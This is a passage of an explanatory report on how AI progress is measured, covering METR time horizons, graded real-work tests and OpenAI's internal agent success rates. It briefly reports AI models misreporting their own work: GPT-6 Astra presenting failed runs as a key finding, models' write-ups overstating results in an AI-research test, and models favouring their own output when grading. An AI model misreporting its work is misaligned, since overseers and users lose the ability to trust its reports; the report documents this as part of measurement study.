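| 64 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |

A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% therefore has a one-hour horizon at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. By the same curve, someone who needs the four-hour model to succeed 98% of the time could give it only tasks of less than five minutes, but nobody has measured horizons at that reliability. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, estimated in a January note for METR (2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied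 tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

The 80% and 50% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% one. If a new model starts to solve some very long tasks but does no better on short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter. For example, if the 50% horizon h rose from 4 hours to 12 and the slope β fell from 1 to 0.5, the 80% horizon would drop from 60 minutes to 45, even though the model had improved.

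### What counts as a four-hour task

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every four-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

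The people whom METR times are also new to the code they work on. When Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to make some fixes to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A four-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take someone who knows the project 13 to 48 minutes.

Horizons differ widely between kinds of work. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. The method does not fit *SWE-Lancer*, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found that the price of a job, which should roughly follow the hours it takes, did not correlate with models' success, and Kwa still does not know why. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits METR's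 curve to a set of mathematical programming puzzles, treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than constants of a model. METR's headline number likewise covers only self-contained software work, so it would not show a plateau in other kinds of work.

### From seven months to 3.6

In the first version, from March 2025, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, while o3, which the researchers added later, reached 110 minutes.

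In January 2026 METR revised the tasks. It added 73 and dropped 15, which brought the total to 228, and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling times changed too:

| Period | March 2025 tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely changes, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, the trend became steeper even though most of the models were the same. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The drop in doubling time from 165 days to 131 is therefore not evidence that progress sped up. Better evidence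 is that, within each column, the doubling time is shorter for periods that start later.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, published on 20 November. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about one working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6)), compared with about 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months.

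Some press reports confuse the versions of METR's chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a doubling time of four months to the original chart. The original figure was seven months, and four months is closer to the pace since 2023 on the January 2026 tasks.

The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the 131 days since 2023 and the 89 days since 2024. Because the tasks have also changed again, it is not good evidence of a change of pace. The November figure does indicate that the trend had not levelled off by the autumn of 2026.

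A doubling time can't show when growth in the horizons might level off. METR does not fit an S-curve to them because it has seen no slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. If the latest pace continued, the horizon would grow from Astra's working week to a working month of 167 hours in a little over seven months, by about July 2027. The original trend pointed to 2030. But Kwa warns against reading much into horizons of months or years, since most human projects of that length need collaboration, and METR's earlier tasks involved none.

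### When the tasks are too short for the models

By February 2026 the January tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra cites an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the latest pace. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon. Even so, Kwa saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

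The interval widens because the horizon is the task length at which the curve puts success at 50%, and the suite has few tasks longer than that. The longest of the January tasks take about 30 hours. With β equal to 1, a model with a 100-hour horizon would solve 77% of such tasks, and a model with a 400-hour horizon would solve 93%. On ten tasks, a fourfold difference in horizon would produce only one or two extra successes.

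Faulty tasks would make this worse. If one of those ten were impossible, even a perfect model would solve only 90% of them. An estimate from those ten tasks alone, with the same β, would then put its horizon at 270 hours, and no later model could exceed that.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added no other models to the old chart after that. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and others had no published horizon that summer, and METR says it may skip a release because its capacity is limited. Models set records on FrontierMath and on Epoch's index during those six months, but someone who looked only at the chart could have mistaken the period for a plateau.

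The same imprecision can hide a real halt in improvement. At the latest pace, the horizon roughly triples in six months, but an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's can easily contain a threefold rise. If the best models had stopped improving that February, METR's January tasks could not reliably have shown it.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's time horizons come mainly from tasks that a computer can score. They probably overstate the models' real-world ability, because companies train models on the same kind of task. Kwa points out that automatically graded tasks will overstate this ability unless they are more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, and that such tasks are hard to make.

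To look for a plateau on less tidy work, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the model is working. For tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is useful evidence, but it covers models only up to early 2025, and even the messy tasks had automatic scoring. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged results as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

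The November 2026 update included two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before.

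These two results are compatible because the first is about how well models perform and the second is about how quickly they are improving. A researcher can grade a design as just about acceptable and still have no use for it. If usefulness is the higher standard, as the two results suggest, the number of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs get better. Faisal's summary that "no model cleared the bar" on judgement-heavy work leaves out this improvement.

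The size of the improvement is hard to judge. The evidence is two verbal grades, given a year apart by staff at one organisation, and nobody can say how the step from "clearly below" to "borderline" compares with a tenfold rise in the horizon. The grades are still evidence against a complete standstill in this kind of work. Models fell short of people on philosophical arguments, but that result covers only one date, so it doesn't show whether models are improving or how fast.

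Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI's economic effects to come slowly, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain hard to establish trends on work that is difficult to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are many times longer than those OpenAI and Google measured on their own work.

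### Does the curve create the trend?

In its formula, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for a model by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They converted human time into difficulty for AI with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data. For METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, the curve was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models than shorter ones.

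Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell in the flat stretch. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they tried, though most of the improvement came from the same mid-range models.

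They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, and rescaled the plot, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. So the chart seems to record ability on these tasks accurately, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

Their main worry is longer tasks, because nobody knows whether the straight line continues beyond 30 hours. If difficulty rises steeply there, the same gain in ability will add fewer hours to the horizon, and the chart will start to level off even though models are improving as fast as before. If difficulty hardly rises, a modest improvement in ability will lengthen the horizon sharply.

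The blogger shash42 (2025) suspected in *How to game the METR plot* that METR's formula produces the exponential trend almost by itself. In the comments, a METR employee, speaking personally, tried a different curve and still got exponential growth. Another reader estimated each horizon without a curve, using only tasks of similar length, and got wider intervals but much the same trend. The employee attributed the exponential growth to the task lengths being spread out on a logarithmic scale while the models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

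That explanation doesn't settle which of the two a reader should care about. A commenter on the post noted that o3 had a raw score of 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the raw score rose nine points and the horizon rose from 94 minutes to 289 on the tasks METR then used. A sceptic could present the nine-point gain as a disappointing return on a year of heavy investment.

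Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that scores rank models without measuring the gaps between them, an objection that also applies to Epoch's index. METR's measure partly avoids this problem because its hours are based on how long people, rather than models, take to do the tasks. But a model with twice the time horizon is not in any obvious sense twice as good an engineer.

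### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some of these times come from a few attempts and others are guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. An error in the times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours, even before sampling error. METR also ignores failed attempts, although someone giving up after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. Taking these attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

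Doubling times, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation. If all the tasks take 2.3 times as long as METR assumes, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and the number of doublings between any two models is unchanged. METR's estimate of the growth rate, which is what matters for detecting a plateau, is therefore more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves.

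An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the measured growth rate. In January 2026 METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates were double the true times, Opus 4.6's horizon would be closer to 6 hours than 12, while the original GPT-4's would still be 3.5 minutes. The average doubling time between the two models would then be 5.2 months instead of 4.6. If the estimates were too low, growth would look slower than it was.

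ErnestScribbler could not test one such bias. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish sooner, so those tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them too. That would understate the time horizons of recent models. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

### Few tasks, and companies that could train for them

The record time horizons of early 2025 depended on very few tasks. shash42 counted only 14 that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were then advancing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It failed all six tasks between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, which pulled the whole curve down. One or two more successes would have lengthened the horizon noticeably.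 Kwa considered the original number of tasks adequate for the long-run trend, but agreed that the shortage of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem.

With so few tasks, targeted training could have a large effect. Most of the tasks longer than a minute come from a collection called HCAST, whose makers have published a description of each one. A company could use the descriptions to generate similar problems and train a model on them. The post does not accuse any company of doing this to climb METR's chart. But companies have commercial reasons to train models in machine learning engineering and cybersecurity, and that training would also make horizons grow faster than ability at work the companies care less about.

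The fixes to METR's own software are a partial check for memorisation, because models had not seen them in training. Kwa and colleagues found that models did about as well on these fixes as the contractors' times would predict, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the horizons of that period. But the set was small, and companies train their models to fix software. A model that had practised on thousands of other bugs would do well on these without being any better at choosing which experiment to run next.

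## Real work graded by people

In a real-work test, models do tasks taken from actual jobs, and people grade the results to a professional standard. People do the grading because a program can't tell whether a client would accept a report or whether an experiment was worth running. These tests measure practical work more closely than any benchmark, but they are slow and expensive, so only a few have tracked models over more than a handful of dates.

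### How a job becomes a test

The best-known example is GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025 and whose tasks cover 44 occupations. OpenAI designed the tasks with professionals who had at least four years' experience in their field, and 14 on average, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Each task comes with the files the professional would have had. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and deliver an Excel file.

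GDPval's graders compare the model's file with one that a professional made for the same task. Epoch AI instead uses a rubric, a list of requirements for good work, and the score is the share that the model's work meets. A rubric shows how close a failed attempt came, but it can miss a fault that nobody thought to list.

### Epoch's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch tested models on its own work three times in 2026. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho, lead author of the paper behind Epoch's capability index, describes how he tried in February to hand three of his own tasks to AI. He chose tasks he expected to be hard for AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and decided he would not use any of the results.

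| Ho's task | Result in February 2026 | When he gave AI a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but he would rather start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two publishing systems | Main text copied to one system, footnotes invented | Mid-2028 |

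The last task is tedious office work that takes Ho about two hours. One agent couldn't select the whole document and instead read it one screenshot at a time. Ho put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 5% for the article and 10% for each of the other two tasks.

In a more formal round in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had about as much background as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt per task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. Epoch would have rejected the same work or sent it back for revision if an employee had handed it in.

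Less than a month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round with six models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. Astra's predecessor had also averaged 65% in October.

The models failed in February, October and November, so the verdicts alone show no progress. The February results can't be compared with the later ones because Ho judged them by himself, without a rubric, and let the model revise its article after about forty comments. The October and November rounds are more alike, since both applied Epoch's employee standard and included data-centre analysis and research. The best score rose by 17 points from one version of Fable to the next, which would indicate progress if Epoch also kept the individual tasks and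 the grading the same.

Even then, chance could account for some of the rise, because the test has only 11 tasks. Suppose the gap between two models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average gap is then 25/√11, or 7.5 points, and a 17-point gap is 2.3 standard errors. If the standard deviation is 35 points, the gap is only 1.6 standard errors. So the series gives moderate evidence that Anthropic's models were still improving at this work and no evidence that OpenAI's were. Two rounds a few weeks apart can't show whether either pattern will last.

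Epoch also dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try. This makes sense for an employer, but dropping the task distorts the trend. If the chart task had scored 100% beside 11 others averaging 65%, the average would have been 68%. If Epoch removes every task that models learn to do, only tasks that models fail will remain. Epoch could then report every year, until it ran out of tasks, that no model met the standard.

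The failures have changed. In February they included made-up footnotes and wrong numbers. In October, Hong and colleagues described a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. In November the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to identify the key findings. Most of the later failures were errors of judgement. The tasks changed too, so this is only a hint that models are making fewer of the simpler errors.

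A similar shift appears in AA-Briefcase, an Artificial Analysis test of multi-week office projects with thousands of scattered emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models fail at basic execution and that the errors change as models improve.

### Short assignments and whole projects

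By February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, and Ho thought that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better. He noted that the economic effects of AI remained small. He thought GDPval's tasks, as benchmark tasks usually are, were too clean and self-contained to represent the messy work of a real job.

The same models do much worse on the Remote Labor Index. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. Claude Opus 4.6, which Ho expected to beat the experts on GDPval, had an automation rate of 4.17%, or 10 projects.

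Both tests measure whether the model's work is as good as a professional's, so most of the difference in results must come from the kind of work involved. One GDPval task is to write a single email answering a question about a pension plan. A freelance client, by contrast, is paying for a finished product, and one unusable file can ruin it. A model can therefore score near the top of one test and near the bottom of the other.

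The best automation rate rose quickly during 2026. The figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project, and says the rise from 2.5% took eight months. That rise is a gain of 2.0 in log-odds, the same as going from 50% to 88%, though in percentage points it looks like slow progress towards a distant goal. It is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck.

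Part of the improvement comes from better scaffolding, the software around the model. Only the last three models in the table had it, and nobody has published how the earlier ones would do with it. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had the newer scaffolding, and Fable completed nearly twice as many projects, which probably reflects a better model.

The index does not yet cover the autumn of 2026, since the newest model in these results dates from June. Frequent updates are expensive because people do the grading. Evaluating five more models would require another 1,200 comparisons, and some of the work being compared took a professional days to complete. Ho estimates that GDPval, with its hundreds of experts, probably cost millions of dollars to build.

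### Which jobs to include

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, launched its own test, GDPx, on 1 November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. It argues that many ordinary tasks already don't justify the price of the best model, so a test of frontier models should cover the work where such models matter most. GDPx deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Its 206 tasks, made with 14 specialist suppliers, come from 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading, law, materials science and AI research.

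That choice affects how fast models seem to improve. In this invented example, the newer model is much better at chip design and hardly better at office correspondence:

| | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office correspondence | 90% | 92% | 2 |
| Chip design | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| Average, 90% correspondence | 83% | 89% | 6 |
| Average, 30% correspondence | 41% | 70% | 29 |

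The same results could accurately be reported as a near-plateau if the jobs are weighted by how many people do them, or as a leap if they are weighted by their value to frontier users. Companies have good reason to train hardest for the fields where customers pay most, so GDPx is probably one of the last places where a general slowdown would appear. It is also a poor guide to whether models are still improving at ordinary office work.

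Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on launch day, 12%. By 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%. If these are simple pass rates, the top score rose by about two standard errors, and Astra led Fable by less than one. But on Epoch's tasks, Fable was 17 points ahead of Astra in the same month. Kan and colleagues find OpenAI's newest models very unpleasant to work with despite their ability. That could matter more when the graders are future colleagues checking a chart or an article.

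Safety restrictions also affect GDPx scores. The leading models sometimes refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and a refusal scores zero. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra had weaker automatic filters than GPT-6 Astra, though the newer model itself refused some tasks that the old filters had blocked. If a company loosens its filters, its model's score can rise without any gain in ability, and stricter filters can hide a gain. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They think either ranking is defensible as the correct one.

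### Where to set the pass mark

METR's study of SWE-bench fixes found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that AI agents wrote and that passed the automatic tests. The study somewhat disadvantaged the agents, because human contributors can usually revise a fix after a reviewer objects, and the agents could not.

A stricter standard lowers the scores but does not necessarily change the trend. If maintainers always accept half of the fixes that pass the tests, their acceptance rate across all fixes rises from 20% to 40% when the automatic score rises from 40% to 80%. Both scores double, though the maintainers' score gains half as many points. The automatic trend would be misleading if newer models were learning to satisfy the tests without writing better code. Maintainers would then accept a shrinking share of the passing fixes, and their overall acceptance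 rate could stay flat while the automatic score rose.

Rubrics raise a similar problem, because someone has to decide how many requirements a model must meet to succeed. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability p, its chance of meeting all 20 is p²⁰. The table shows this chance and the chance of meeting at least 16.

| Average share of requirements met | Tasks with at least 16 of 20 met | Tasks with all 20 met |
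|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.0001% |
| 65% | 12% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 72% | 2% |
| 90% | 96% | 12% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 36% |
| 99% | 100% | 82% |

A rise in the average from 65% to 82%, like the one in Epoch's best score, would barely change the share of perfect results, but it would sharply increase the share that pass with a mark of 16. As the average rises from 90% to 99%, the share scoring at least 16 can hardly increase, while the share of perfect results goes from 12% to 82%. The pass mark therefore affects when progress looks flat.

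Real errors are not independent. A model that misunderstands an assignment fails many requirements together and may do well on the next task, so perfect results should appear somewhat earlier than in the table. They are still rare. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks the models by a rating that combines the rubric with head-to-head comparisons of analysis and presentation, so a model can have a clear lead even if it completes hardly any tasks perfectly.

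Hong and colleagues prefer the strict standard. As long as a result contains mistakes, a person has to find and fix them, so they expect much of the economic effect to come only as models meet the standard on one task after another. Their argument is persuasive for work that an employer wants to hand over completely. But a flawed draft can still save time if correcting it takes less work than starting afresh, so models may be quite valuable before they meet the standard. Employers also have different standards. In November two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, which was still below what Epoch expects of its staff. An employer that normally hires contractors for such work could have considered the task solved.

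### What disagreement between graders does to a trend

Experts often disagree about whether a piece of work is good enough. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a set of notes that apparently concern GDPval, puts agreement between human graders at 71%. To see what this could do to a trend, suppose that every verdict is a simple yes or no and that each grader is right with probability r, independently of the others. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

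r² + (1 − r)² = 0.71, which gives r ≈ 0.82

A test with one such grader per task would then record

measured success = 0.82 × true success + 0.18 × (1 − true success)

If graders misjudge 18% of answers, a true rise in success rate from 10% to 90% would appear as a rise from 24% to 76%, which is about a third smaller. A perfect model would score only 82%, as it would on a fixed test with errors in 18% of its answer key. Taking the majority verdict of three graders would raise that ceiling to about 91% but triple the cost of grading.

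Graders do not always make mistakes this often. If the Remote Labor Index's evaluators had wrongly accepted 18% of the failed projects, the index could not have started as low as 2.5%. Most early failures were probably easy to spot. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article wrote that 45.6% of failures on the index were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

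Grading errors should become more of a problem as models improve. Graders reportedly agree most about weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. When a model's report is nearly as good as the expert's, the verdict depends more on the grader's taste. Scores could therefore start to flatten as models approach the human standard, even if the models keep improving at the same pace.

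Automatic graders are cheaper than human experts, and according to the notes, one based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less when grading work by capable OpenAI models. In Epoch's November round, models preferred their own output to better human work. If a company uses one of its models to grade later ones, preferences the models share could raise scores from one generation to the next without any improvement that a client would notice.

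Epoch's staff grade work that they would otherwise do themselves, so they know exactly what they need. But their grades also reflect one organisation's taste in charts and prose, and other employers might have accepted some of the work that Epoch rejected, or found faults that Epoch overlooked. This affects the measured level of performance more than its rate of improvement, as long as Epoch's standard stays the same. That standard may rise over several years, because people who use good models every day may come to expect more.

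### Open-ended AI research

The failures of judgement in Epoch's research tasks also appear in two other tests from 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work, so the agents could not have copied the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the study does not show a trend over time.

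*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) uses measurements instead of reviewers' opinions. Models had to invent a new training method, and Owen compared their gains with the gain from a method researchers had recently found. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the researchers' gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results, so a grader who read only the write-ups would have rated the work too highly.

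Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so some of their gain may have come from remembering it. Nobody can tell how much, which makes the gain weak evidence of progress. A fair repeat would need a discovery more recent than any of the models compared. Discoveries may also differ in how hard they are to find, which makes it difficult to build a trend from one-off tests like this.

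## Records of AI companies' own use, and of discoveries

One-off tests like Owen's are hard to combine into a trend. AI companies have a longer record, because their researchers give agents tasks every day, and OpenAI has published success rates for such tasks over most of 2026. The tasks are real research work, which few benchmarks can include. But the agents did not get the same tasks in March and October, so a change in the success rate may reflect a change in the tasks.

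### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI published the first figures in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts past sessions by outcome. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would have taken a person, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. It also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 have no clear outcome, this method gives a success rate of 50%, though the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

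In the September figures, a task could count as a success even if a person had stepped in. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one intervention. The hours are estimates of how long a person would take to do the tasks, not how long agents took, as Fortune (2026) described them.

On 18 November OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* post with an updated method and a stricter count, which included only tasks that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates, from which the odds follow:

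| Estimated human time | March | October | Gain in points | Odds in March | Odds in October | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 2.9 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 3.6 |

Agents improved by the same number of percentage points on both groups of tasks, but they improved somewhat more on the longer tasks when measured in odds, which account for the bend in the S-curve. Both gains were slightly more than one log-odds unit in seven months.

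The rises are unlikely to be due to chance. In September OpenAI left out any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions. If it kept that minimum in November, each rise is at least 2.5 standard errors.

### What the staff chose to delegate

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures do not isolate changes in ability. Such a change could matter a great deal, because success rates varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents fail 75% of the coding tasks, but the 75% would also include tasks they completed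 with some help.

The odds of success are about 11 times higher for monitoring than for inference code, a much larger difference than the gain between March and October. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore produce the whole rise. Suppose these were the only two kinds of work and agents never got better at either. If researchers delegated only inference code, the success rate would be 25%. If monitoring then grew to 39% of the tasks, the rate would be

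0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% = 46%

OpenAI reported in its September post that monitoring was one of the uses that had grown most between January and August. But it also reported that researchers were delegating more high-level work and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate if such tasks are harder than others of the same estimated length. Many monitoring tasks may also take a person less than two hours, in which case they would not affect either row of the table. An outsider would need success rates for each kind of work at each length in both months to separate these effects.

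### Activity and output

OpenAI's other figures mostly measure how much its staff use agents. In mid-August, the median researcher used over $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October, the median had risen to $2,400, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Part of the increase may come from switching to more expensive models. If a new model costs twice as much per token and writes twice as many tokens, the daily dollar figure quadruples even if the agents complete no more work.

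Running time has the same weakness. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown a matching increase in scientific output. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the October average at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, and also notes that running time reveals little about quality. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025.

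A drop in requests for human help is better evidence that the agents are useful, because it doesn't depend on anyone grading their answers. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Traffic also fell on one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people.

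There is less evidence about the agents' research judgement. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised that judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. This could indicate improvement in one of the agents' weakest areas, but the researchers work for the company that sells Codex.

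OpenAI also chooses the standards it reports against. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October its agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both statements can be true because the definition allows for human direction, but a reader who saw only the announcement would probably have expected a higher percentage.

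Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it says that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. This finding concerns the speed of the whole research process, so it does not conflict with rising success on individual tasks. If agents do half the work instantly and people take as long as before over the rest, the whole process is at most twice as fast. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled could also be right, since the companies may differ.

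### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, set out his doubts about AI self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) before OpenAI's November data came out. He then compared those data and figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon with the horizons that METR's chart would predict.

Naam's comparison uses the length of task that agents complete with 80% success. His ratios imply that this is about 12 minutes for agents inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes for those inside Google. He then estimated a METR horizon for the same models by converting their ECI scores into hours, and the results were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If he used the same internal figures throughout, the converted horizons are between six and seven hours. For *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own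 development, the ratios were 111 and 114.

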